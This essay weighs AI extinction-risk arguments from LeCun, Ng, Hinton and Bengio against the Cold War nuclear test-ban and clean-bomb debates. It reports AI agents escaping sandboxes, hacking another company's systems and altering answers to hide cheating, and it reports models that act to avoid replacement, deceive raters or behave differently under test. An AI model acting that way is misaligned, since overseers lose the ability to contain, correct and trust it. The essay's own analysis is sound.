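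In an online debate that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the standard objection to LeCun's view. He argued that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine one open-ended goal and no safeguards, and that engineers could correct the goal as problems appeared. He thought that if a general-purpose AI did go wrong, an AI built solely to stop it would win, just as a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human. This comparison is a problem for his argument about language models, because it implies that AI could be deadly without matching human intelligence.

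Hinton and Bengio can accept nearly everything LeCun says about evolution, because their argument doesn't require a drive to dominate. Ma quotes Hinton's complaint about current systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", when it ought to be human well-being. Bengio also points to training data, which LeCun's account leaves out. Language models learn from people's writing, and people often write about staying alive and controlling their circumstances, so a model may reproduce those patterns even though no engineer wanted them. Bengio says that he uses words like "seek" as shorthand, as one might say that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument doesn't require the machine to have experiences.

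The disagreement is therefore mainly about safeguards. LeCun thinks engineers can write suitable limits into a machine's objective. Bengio thinks present methods don't allow this, because developers train models by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, and a model can earn approval by flattering or deceiving the raters. His evidence includes tests in which models appeared to act to avoid replacement. This evidence is limited because researchers invented the situations, and the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. But a model that acted out the same story with access to real computers could still do damage.

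### The incidents of 2026

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents and called them "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a program away from other computers. He blamed poor human oversight and said many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

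He is partly right. The agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so it isn't very mysterious that they exploited one. A safety researcher at OpenAI also named weak security as a major problem. Better sandboxes would presumably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face.

An insecure sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they hid what they were doing. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on September 23, lists altering answers to conceal cheating among the examples of misconduct, though this was not part of the assignment. Earlier that month, Bengio had suggested that training was the cause. If a hidden cheat earns the same reward as an honest success, trial and error will make hidden cheating more common. Agents whose goals overlap will also do better if they communicate. He called these explanations hypotheses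 and said the behavior could become more severe as models improve unless developers change how they train them.

Marius Hobbhahn, whose organization Apollo Research tests models for deception, told Scientific American that several companies' models behave in similar ways, so the cause is probably not a peculiarity of one company's training. He said the companies also stand to gain billions of dollars from fixing the problem "and they still can't do it". He added that the science is too immature to show whether such behavior is inevitable.

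In late September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. LeCun could reasonably take this as more proof of bad engineering, while Bengio could take it as a sign that good engineering is harder than LeCun supposes. On balance, the concealment favors Bengio's explanation, at least in part. But the concealment doesn't establish extinction risk, because a system that cheats on a task and hides the cheating is very far from one that could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

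### Remote dangers and small probabilities

In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet landed. The argument is that limited time and money should go to the harm AI already causes, and that engineers who try to make an unknown future machine safe will probably prepare for the wrong one. Ng has also argued that AI would help against threats he takes more seriously, such as pandemics, so slowing it down could lead to more deaths.

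In December 2023 Ng reported in *The Batch*, his newsletter, that he had given the language model GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide, adding that humans were the main source. GPT-4 never used the command, however he phrased the request, and instead proposed things like a publicity campaign. The result fits Hinton's remark that a really smart AI would understand what people meant. It is little evidence about Hinton's greater worry, that an AI might understand its users perfectly well and take control anyway to get the job done. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

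Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He does not object to people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it is very harmful when such talk dominates public debate, partly because of its effect on young people.

Hinton's main reply is that the danger is no longer remote. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview he gave on October 6, reports that he thinks governments may have only one or two years to prepare, especially if AI begins to help develop the next generation of AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in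 the very near term". AI researchers' forecasts have often been wrong in both directions, and these may be too. But the comparison with Mars is out of date, because in 2015 no AI agent could attack another company's computers.

Bengio's reply would apply even if the danger were unlikely. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he said that even a 1 percent chance of something going terribly wrong was unacceptable to him. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 1 percent or a millionth of that. If a ban were justified whenever someone gave an imaginable catastrophe a 1 percent probability, governments would have to ban many things.

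In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) observes that people who confidently dismiss AI risk often leave it unclear what they are confident about. They may think the risk is practically zero, or they may accept that it is real but think policy should ignore it. Chappell finds both positions unreasonable. LeCun clearly holds the first, while Ng's comparison with Mars is compatible with either.

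### How fast technology spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for calm. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, and their argument doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can learn, but they point out that electricity took a long time to have its effect. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps, which are inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to change their habits. They expect the last step to take decades, particularly where mistakes can kill people, because hospitals and similar institutions want proof that a system is reliable.

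They also distinguish intelligence from power. An intelligent system can do great harm only if it can act on the world, and they expect organizations to test systems in minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. A machine that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to kill people for the sake of the climate would already have failed at the minor jobs.

LeCun has made similar arguments. Speaking about jobs, he told Axios that new technologies have historically needed 15 years to deliver their promised gains in productivity. 박 reported that in Seoul he applied the idea to extinction, saying that because AI advances gradually in many fields, an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

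The July attack is hard to reconcile with this picture, because the agents were still in test environments. They didn't need a hospital or a power company to adopt them first, and nobody had decided to trust them with access to Hugging Face. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers. Hinton told Kennedy that the industry was close to "recursive self improvement", the stage when AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

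Hinton's experience supports both sides. He told his October interviewer that he had discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, work that used to take about a week. But choosing the problem and interpreting the results still depended on his decades of experience, according to Huxiu. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect human judgment to remain a bottleneck. If it does, institutions may have the time they need. But research could speed up far more than the history of electric motors suggests if AI systems also learn to choose good problems.

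### What the skeptics would regulate

A researcher can accept any of these arguments and still support some regulation. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft. He had earlier compared AI to turbojets, which he said "were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe" (Taylor 2023). The same article reported that he opposed rules that would stall development or keep research "under lock and key". He would regulate products but not research. Ng likewise wants laws to cover particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but think it would be a mistake to restrict powerful models to a few approved developers.

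Bengio asked the Security Council to license the most advanced AI like aircraft, medicine and nuclear energy, and told AFP that the world needs guardrails like nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Hinton wants developers to prove to independent evaluators that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. He told his October interviewer that AI development would not stop and that people should not refuse to use AI because of the risk.

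The two camps partly agree on safety standards but disagree about when they should apply. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying crashes, a method that works if each accident is small enough to leave survivors who can learn from it. LeCun expects AI accidents to be that small. Bengio thinks some may not be, so he asked the council to require proof of safety before a company even trains a system.

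### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

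The question's wording affected the answers more than it should have. Grace and colleagues asked a different, randomly chosen group about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, double the median for the broader question, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Most respondents were evidently guessing, and the figures are better evidence of widespread unease than of the size of the risk.

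AI Impacts had run smaller surveys in 2016 and 2022, with 352 and 738 respondents, and in both the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was also 5 percent. Expectations about timing changed much more. In 2022 researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same chance for 2047. All these surveys took place well before the incidents of 2026.

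For the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About 66 percent of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

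Many respondents fit neither description neatly. Of the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research:

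| Idea | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values reliably) | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser) | 8% |

The respondents who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concluded that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

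The survey is too weak to show this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and were very worried, which could explain part of the correlation by itself. The response rate was about 10 percent, and people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

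Field ran one direct test of whether unfamiliarity was a cause. Respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the other an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that the warnings had any effect. This result doesn't support unfamiliarity as a cause, but it doesn't rule it out either, because each respondent read only one short text. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's position, since Bengio mentions in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the two have debated many times.

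### What would change their minds

After meeting in June 2023, Hinton and Ng said they agreed that AI models understand the world, and that AI scientists needed a rough consensus on the risks, like the one among climate scientists, for governments to make good policy. They hoped to reach it by working through the technical questions one at a time. More than three years later there is no such consensus, but it is possible to list the main questions and the kinds of evidence that should count.

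| Question | Evidence that should worry skeptics | Evidence that should reassure Hinton and Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Can current methods produce general intelligence? | Language models make major discoveries in many fields where nobody can check the answers quickly | Several years of larger models bring little progress outside mathematics and software |
| Does training produce a tendency to seek control? | Models from several companies deceive or resist their operators even with clear instructions and secure sandboxes | Better instructions and training end the deception, and it stays away as models improve |
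| Will institutions have time to adapt? | AI systems run AI research without people, and progress speeds up sharply | AI research continues to depend on human judgment and slow experiments |

The second row is the most important, because LeCun's confidence would be hard to justify if well-designed systems went on deceiving people. Reassuring evidence is also hardest to get there. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an article about the international AI safety report that Bengio chairs, lists early signs of "situational awareness" among the worrying new abilities, meaning that a model can sometimes tell when researchers are testing it. A model may then behave well in a test only because it recognized the test. The concern is legitimate, but skeptics can fairly object that no test could refute the warning if bad behavior confirms it and good behavior doesn't count against it. To get around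 this, researchers would need to look inside the models, or observe them in ordinary use without the models detecting it.

No experiment will settle what chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Pauling and Teller likewise could not settle by measurement who had the burden of proof in their debate over nuclear testing.

### A danger without a dose

Pauling and Teller could at least base their calculations on measurements of fallout, and their estimates of genetic harm differed by only a factor of ten.

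A similar calculation for AI might look like this:

chance of extinction = chance that somebody builds an AI capable of it × chance that this AI acts against people × chance that people fail to stop it

Nobody has measured any of the three probabilities. Multiplying invented values of 90, 50 and 50 percent gives a 22.5 percent chance of extinction, while 50, 2 and 5 percent gives 0.05 percent, which is 450 times smaller. Real estimates are even further apart. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. At a New York City Council hearing in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was, Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

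It is also harder to reason from small harms to large ones with AI than with radiation. Leukemia from a low dose of radiation is the same disease as leukemia from a high dose, so geneticists could extrapolate from one to the other and argue about the shape of the curve. An AI cheating on a test is a different kind of harm from human extinction, so a forecaster who reasons from one to the other has to assume that AI will become much more capable, that the tendency to cheat will survive further training, and that human defenses will fail.

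Researchers can copy an AI model, give it the same task thousands of times and change one condition at a time, which the fallout scientists could not do with children who drank contaminated milk. AI researchers should therefore be able to determine fairly quickly whether bad instructions, weak sandboxes or reinforcement learning caused the behavior of the summer of 2026. But they can't run the same experiments on a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

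## Offering a safer technology in place of a ban

A scientist who opposes a limit can concede that the present technology is dangerous, at least in part, and promise that further development will make it safe. If only further development can do that, a limit would block the safer version and leave everyone with the dangerous one.

The White House aide F. M. Dearborn secretly made this case to President Eisenhower in February 1958. His *Memorandum to the President* (Dearborn, 1958) recommended a stockpile of clean weapons of every size. Clean nuclear weapons get most of their energy from fusion, so they produce much less fallout for their yield. John Morse, a navy captain on the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied the detailed argument. He wrote that scientists disagreed about the danger of fallout from tests, but that fallout from a nuclear war would be far worse. The stockpile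 contained no clean weapons, and nobody could develop wholly clean ones without more tests, so he argued that a test ban would preserve the threat from the "dirty weapons waiting to be used".

Dearborn wanted Eisenhower to pledge that the United States would make and use only clean weapons as soon as it could, and to offer the Soviet Union the principles behind them. He hoped this rival norm would put the Soviet government on the defensive.

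The argument had some merit, because a test ban would not have removed any bombs from anyone's arsenal. But Pauling's petitioners were complaining about fallout from tests, which a ban would end immediately without any new invention. Clean weapons would mainly reduce fallout in a future war, and only if armed forces chose to use them.

### How a bomb can be 95 percent clean

A hydrogen bomb starts with a small fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. This trigger compresses and heats a second stage containing fusion fuel, whose light atoms join and release more energy. Fission leaves behind strontium-90 and many other radioactive fragments, and fusion does not. In an ordinary hydrogen bomb, however, fast neutrons from the fusion fuel also split the uranium surrounding it. This extra fission can supply more than half the total energy. About 10 of the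 15 megatons in the Castle Bravo test came from fission.

Designers can make the weapon cleaner by replacing the outer uranium with a metal that doesn't split, such as lead. They lose the energy the uranium would have released, so a clean weapon has to be heavier to produce the same explosion. They also still need the trigger. For a one-megaton weapon (1,000 kilotons) that is 95 percent clean:

fission yield = 1,000 kilotons × 0.05 = 50 kilotons

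The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, so this clean weapon would produce more than three times as much fission debris.

A one-megaton weapon that was 95 percent clean, meaning that only 5 percent of its energy came from fission, would still be a real improvement. Teller and Latter's estimate of 200 cases of leukemia or bone cancer per megaton of fission implies that it would cause about 10 cases worldwide, compared with 100 from a one-megaton weapon that got half its energy from fission. But a war would involve many weapons. In March 1958 officials told Eisenhower about a war game in which the two sides exploded 7,000 megatons. If every bomb had been 95 percent clean, all the bombs together would have released 350 megatons of fission energy, seven times as much as all the tests up to then.

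Fusion causes another problem, because its neutrons make the surrounding soil, water and air radioactive. Designers considered trapping the neutrons inside the bomb with boron, but they first had to slow them down with a plastic that itself produced radioactive carbon. "So you're back where you started from," a Livermore designer told the historian Gregg Herken in an interview quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*.

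### The White House meeting of June 24, 1957

The government first promoted clean weapons in July 1956 to calm public alarm. An army general, James Gavin, had testified that an American attack on Russia could kill hundreds of millions of Europeans if the wind blew the wrong way. Hewlett and Holl write in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the White House asked the commission for a press release about reduced fallout. Teller at first objected that any mention of clean bombs would give Soviet designers a useful hint. Strauss issued the statement anyway and said that the latest Pacific tests had been valuable "from a humanitarian aspect". The physicist Ralph Lapp replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Strauss had invented "humanitarian H-bombs".

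By the following spring Strauss was using clean weapons as an argument against a test ban. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was negotiating with the Soviet Union in London and favored suspending tests for a year. In April 1957 Strauss told a meeting of officials that the country would lose a year of testing just as it was about to develop a relatively clean hydrogen bomb, and warned that scientists would drift away from the weapons laboratories. On May 29 the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced that weapons with greatly reduced fallout would join the stockpile.

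The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the nuclear program, then brought the laboratory scientists to Eisenhower. In June the committee heard from Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, who headed Livermore's theoretical division. Senator Henry Jackson, who had already visited Livermore and been impressed, said its scientists dreamed of making bombs "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". The soap was advertised as 99.44 percent pure. Representative Sterling Cole, a Republican on the committee, told Strauss about the testimony and the plan for the three men to see the president. Strauss took them to the White House on the morning of June 24. Time's *The Clean Bomb* reports that the conference lasted 45 minutes.

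The scientists told Eisenhower that they could already make bombs that were about 96 percent clean and that with more tests they could eventually make completely clean ones. They said giving up the chance would be a crime against humanity. They also described peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Eisenhower replied that he couldn't object to such a program, but that world opinion had turned strongly against testing and the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". At the end he suggested sharing the technology with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviet Union. This was logical, since Americans would be safer if Soviet bombs were clean too. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster to tell the president that sharing was a bad idea.

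Two days later Eisenhower repeated the promise to the press. He said the scientists wanted four or five more years of tests to produce "an absolutely clean bomb", with "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders". On July 3, in remarks that appear in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957), he said the scientists' bombs now produced only 4 percent of the fallout of "the original bomb" and invited other countries to bring instruments and check.

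The figure was easy to misunderstand because it described the share of a bomb's energy that came from fission, not the amount. A one-megaton weapon that gets 4 percent of its energy from fission releases 40 kilotons that way, so it produces more fission debris than any of the 1945 bombs did.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had also heard the scientists' case but was skeptical, and he wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban. Eisenhower didn't reverse it, and in the same press conference on July 3 he said that his government was talking "very hopefully" about suspending tests. In October, Rabi complained to Eisenhower that the president had been wrong to accept Teller's and Lawrence's views. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower answered that he had seen them because the Joint Committee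 asked him to, and that they were eminent in their field.

### What became of the clean weapon

Strauss and the Livermore scientists had reasons for caution that they did not stress to the president. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned before the meeting that designers could make bombs cleaner only by reducing their yield, and Brotherhood of the Bomb notes that Strauss ignored him. The cleaner bombs the laboratories had built weighed six to eight tons or more, far too heavy for the missiles the armed forces were planning.

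Livermore was also developing a dirty weapon. In 1956 York told the commission that the laboratory was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb for missiles. Its designers expected to double the yield for a given weight by surrounding the fusion fuel with enriched uranium, which would greatly increase the fallout. This work led to the warhead for the navy's Polaris submarine missiles. The scientists may have sincerely wanted clean weapons, but their military customers wanted light weapons and, as Morse admitted in his paper for Dearborn, showed little interest in clean ones. He also conceded that a clean weapon could theoretically be converted into a dirty one.

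The commission tried to arrange the open test that Eisenhower had promised. Its staff thought foreign observers could measure the total yield from the growth of the fireball. They could measure the fission yield from gamma rays given off 5 to 10 seconds after the explosion, when most of the rays come from fission fragments. The fission measurement would be accurate to within a factor of 1.5 to 2, so a bomb with 4 percent fission might appear to have from 2 to 8 percent. That was accurate enough to tell a clean bomb from an ordinary one, but not to confirm the scientists' exact figure.

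Los Alamos scientists didn't want to display a small, untested clean device, because it might burn poorly and get a large share of its yield from fission. Livermore's staff doubted there was time to prepare a convincing demonstration before the 1958 tests. Officials also worried that foreign governments could work out design secrets from the measurements and debris samples.

In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1958) nevertheless invited the United Nations to send observers to the Pacific that summer. The State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement* had provided for fifteen scientists. Livermore's device for the demonstration weighed ten tons, not counting the lead and treated paraffin that would surround it to absorb neutrons. The government cancelled the demonstration, so no independent group ever checked the claim.

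In July 1958 Teller and the chemist Willard Libby, an Atomic Energy commissioner, proposed a compromise in *A Limited Test Moratorium* (Libby and Teller, 1958). The United States and the Soviet Union would each limit the fission fallout escaping their test sites to the equivalent of one megaton a year, or ban such fallout entirely and test underground. Either plan would let work on clean weapons, tactical weapons and light missile warheads continue. Libby and Teller warned that without such an offer, public opinion might force the government to stop testing completely. In Bloomfield's terms, this was creative resistance. The second plan closely resembled the partial test ban that governments adopted five years later.

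Eisenhower suspended all tests at the end of October 1958. When he extended the suspension the following year, Time reported that it was seriously hindering research on compact weapons with reduced fallout. The Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing in September 1961. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The version it tested got roughly 97 percent of its energy from fusion, which made it one of the cleanest bombs ever tested by percentage, but the remaining 3 percent amounted to 1.5 megatons of fission, equal to a hundred Hiroshima bombs.

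Nobody has built the absolutely clean bomb. The laboratories lost nearly three of the four or five years they had asked for to the suspension, but the United States later conducted several hundred more tests, most of them underground, before it stopped in 1992. A lack of tests can't explain the failure. Much of the reason was probably weak demand, since underground testing removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the armed forces continued to prefer light warheads, which depend heavily on fission.

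### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Teller and Strauss had talked of using nuclear explosives to alter the amount of dust in the atmosphere, or to clear the smog from Los Angeles by blowing a hole in the nearby mountains. Livermore's Project Plowshare, which began in 1957, had more practical aims, such as digging harbors and canals and releasing natural gas from rock. Digging required a clean explosive, because the explosion had to break the surface. Morse thought that most peaceful uses would become impossible if tests stopped.

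The largest American digging experiment was the Sedan test of July 1962 in Nevada. A 104-kiloton device, which got about 70 percent of its energy from fusion, moved some 12 million tons of earth and left a crater nearly 400 meters wide. The explosion also spread fallout across several states. An explosion in New Mexico in 1967 increased the flow of natural gas, but the gas was radioactive and no company sold it. Alaskans and scientists had already opposed a plan to blast a harbor near an Inupiat village, and the government dropped it. Plowshare ended in 1977 after 27 tests, without any commercial use.

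The Soviet Union went further, conducting more than 120 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. Some were useful, such as those used to put out fires at runaway gas wells after other methods had failed.

Treaties did obstruct some of these projects. The partial test ban forbids any explosion, peaceful or not, that spreads radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which made it very hard to dig a large canal. But the treaty allowed the gas experiments, which failed because of contamination and cost. Peaceful explosions also created a problem for any ban, because a country could use them to learn about weapons. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The 1996 comprehensive test ban makes no exception for peaceful explosions.

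### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun rejects warnings of human extinction, but he agrees that some current AI is badly designed. In an April 2026 lecture he said that developers were building agents that could not predict the results of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He proposes a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI and set out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

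The design rests on a world model, which is a program that predicts what the world will be like after a given action. The system would work as follows:

1. It converts what its cameras and other sensors detect into a simplified description of the current situation.
2. It generates a possible sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the situation after each action.
4. The system calculates a cost for the whole sequence, by adding a measure of how far it is from completing the task to penalties for breaking any guardrail, such as a rule against hitting people.
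5. It adjusts the sequence to reduce the cost, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

total cost = distance from completing the task + guardrail penalties

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup, a person is in the way, and the robot chooses the route with the lowest score. The direct route scores 5 for the task plus a penalty of 1,000 for hitting the person, while a detour scores 8 with no penalty, so the robot takes the detour. A language model, by contrast, learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, and users can often get around that training with an unusual prompt. LeCun argues that nobody could talk an objective-driven system out of guardrails such as the robot's penalty, because they are part of the calculation that produces every action.

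Researchers have shown that this kind of system can plan, but not that it would be safe. In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories used it to pick up objects and move them, and succeeded in roughly 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This was impressive for so little robot data, but the experiments did not test whether guardrails would restrain a machine that could outthink its designers.

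After leaving Meta, LeCun started AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. He told the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Critics reply that LeCun has said least about the hardest part of the design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write costs that would make a powerful system reliably kind or docile. A programmer can easily penalize a collision, but a penalty for "harming people" has to cover fraud, manipulation and harms nobody has thought of. The guardrails also depend on the world model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the person will step aside, the direct route has a cost of only 5 and the robot takes it. Searching for a low-cost plan can make this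 worse, because the search favors plans whose dangers the model has missed.

The design also gives the machine explicit goals and the ability to plan, which Hinton and Bengio fear in a very capable system. Bengio took the opposite approach in 2025 when he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. A scientist can promise a safer design without opposing limits, as Bengio does by also calling for governments to license the most advanced systems.

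### Openness as a safeguard

LeCun and Ng also argue that AI becomes safer when developers share it openly. In October 2023 both signed a statement organized by the software nonprofit Mozilla. The signatories conceded that people could abuse openly available models but held that public access and scrutiny generally make technology safer. Openly available AI is usually compared to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can inspect, which lets many independent programmers find and repair flaws that its developers missed. LeCun adds that if a few companies alone controlled the best AI, they would have too much power over what people read and believe. On this view, restricting open models by law would hamper the people who make AI safe.

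Good evidence supports part of this. Academic researchers do much of their work on the inner workings of AI with open models, because they can't examine closed ones directly. But the comparison with Linux is imperfect, because a programmer can read and correct a line of code, while an AI model consists of billions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody knows. A developer also can't recall a model once people have copied it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to remove most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released openly.

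Openness would also weaken LeCun's other safeguard. If a company published an objective-driven system in full, anyone who could edit its code could delete the penalties, much as Morse thought engineers could turn a clean weapon into a dirty one. LeCun answers that well-intentioned people will have more and better AI than criminals and will use it to stop them. That may be true of fraud or spam, where defenders can recover from an occasional failure, but it is less reassuring about an attack that has to succeed only once.

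### How the two promises compare

Lawrence and Teller's promise came with a deadline. Eisenhower told the public to expect an absolutely clean bomb in four or five years, so it was clear by the mid-1960s that it had not arrived. LeCun has given no date for safe human-level AI, and his remark about the next five years was only about whether researchers will be confident of the path. Giving no date is more honest, since researchers have predicted progress in AI so poorly, but it also makes it harder to hold him to his promise.

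The cleanness of a bomb was also much easier to test. Observers could have measured the fission yield of a single explosion, and the result would have applied to other bombs of the same design. Testers can check whether an AI system stays within its guardrails in thousands of situations and still miss the one where its world model fails. LeCun's design has an advantage over language models here, because engineers can at least read the written penalties and the predicted cost of each plan.

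The promises also differ in how much they depend on continued development. The weapons laboratories could not perfect a clean bomb without nuclear explosions, so a comprehensive test ban would have stopped the work. LeCun needs much less of what campaigners want to restrict. He considers large language models a dead end, as NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) reports, and V-JEPA 2 is tiny compared with the leading ones. If he is right, a pause in training ever larger language models would slow his research very little and might even bring it more money and talent. He has more reason to fear rules that cover AI research in general.

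A prohibition on superintelligence would eventually affect AMI Labs if the company's research succeeded. But the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made broad scientific agreement on safety one of its conditions for lifting the prohibition, and LeCun could help meet that condition by showing that his guardrails work on less capable machines.

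## Doubting that rivals would keep to an agreement

Some opponents of limits on a technology accept that it is dangerous and don't promise to make it safe. They argue that a rival would sign the agreement, secretly break it and gain an advantage over the countries that kept it. Supporters of limits usually respond by pointing to verification, the methods each party uses to check that the others comply.

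Debates over verification give dissenting scientists unusual power, because they have to describe only one practical way of cheating that inspectors would miss, while a treaty's supporters have to show that inspectors could catch them all. The dissenters don't need to show that anyone intends to cheat that way, and researchers may need years to find an answer.

### The Geneva network

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides of the Cold War work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats tried to negotiate one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the American delegation, with Bethe among his advisers. Lawrence was also a delegate but fell ill during the conference and died soon afterwards. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*,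 point out that nobody in Washington told these scientists how much risk of undetected cheating the United States would accept, so they had to make that political decision themselves.

Monitors can detect explosions in the air or the sea by their sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may produce only a tremor, which monitors have to distinguish from an earthquake. To tell them apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, so every station should record a first motion away from the source. In most earthquakes two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a first motion toward the source. But in a weak tremor, the first motion disappears in the background noise of the earth's crust.

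Only one underground nuclear test had produced useful data, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada in 1957. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the experts concluded from this test that a worldwide network of about 170 control posts would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes would still look like explosions of about that size, and only inspectors at the site could determine whether an explosion had occurred.

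### New data from Nevada

The United States exploded several more devices underground in the Hardtack II series of autumn 1958, just before it suspended testing. Two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave clear enough readings for American seismologists to check the Geneva estimates. They concluded that Rainier's magnitude had been 4.06, not 4.25. Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, so monitors would have to distinguish the same explosion from many more earthquakes. The seismologists also found that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be reliable, not twice as the experts had assumed. On the new figures, about 1,500 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of five kilotons or more.

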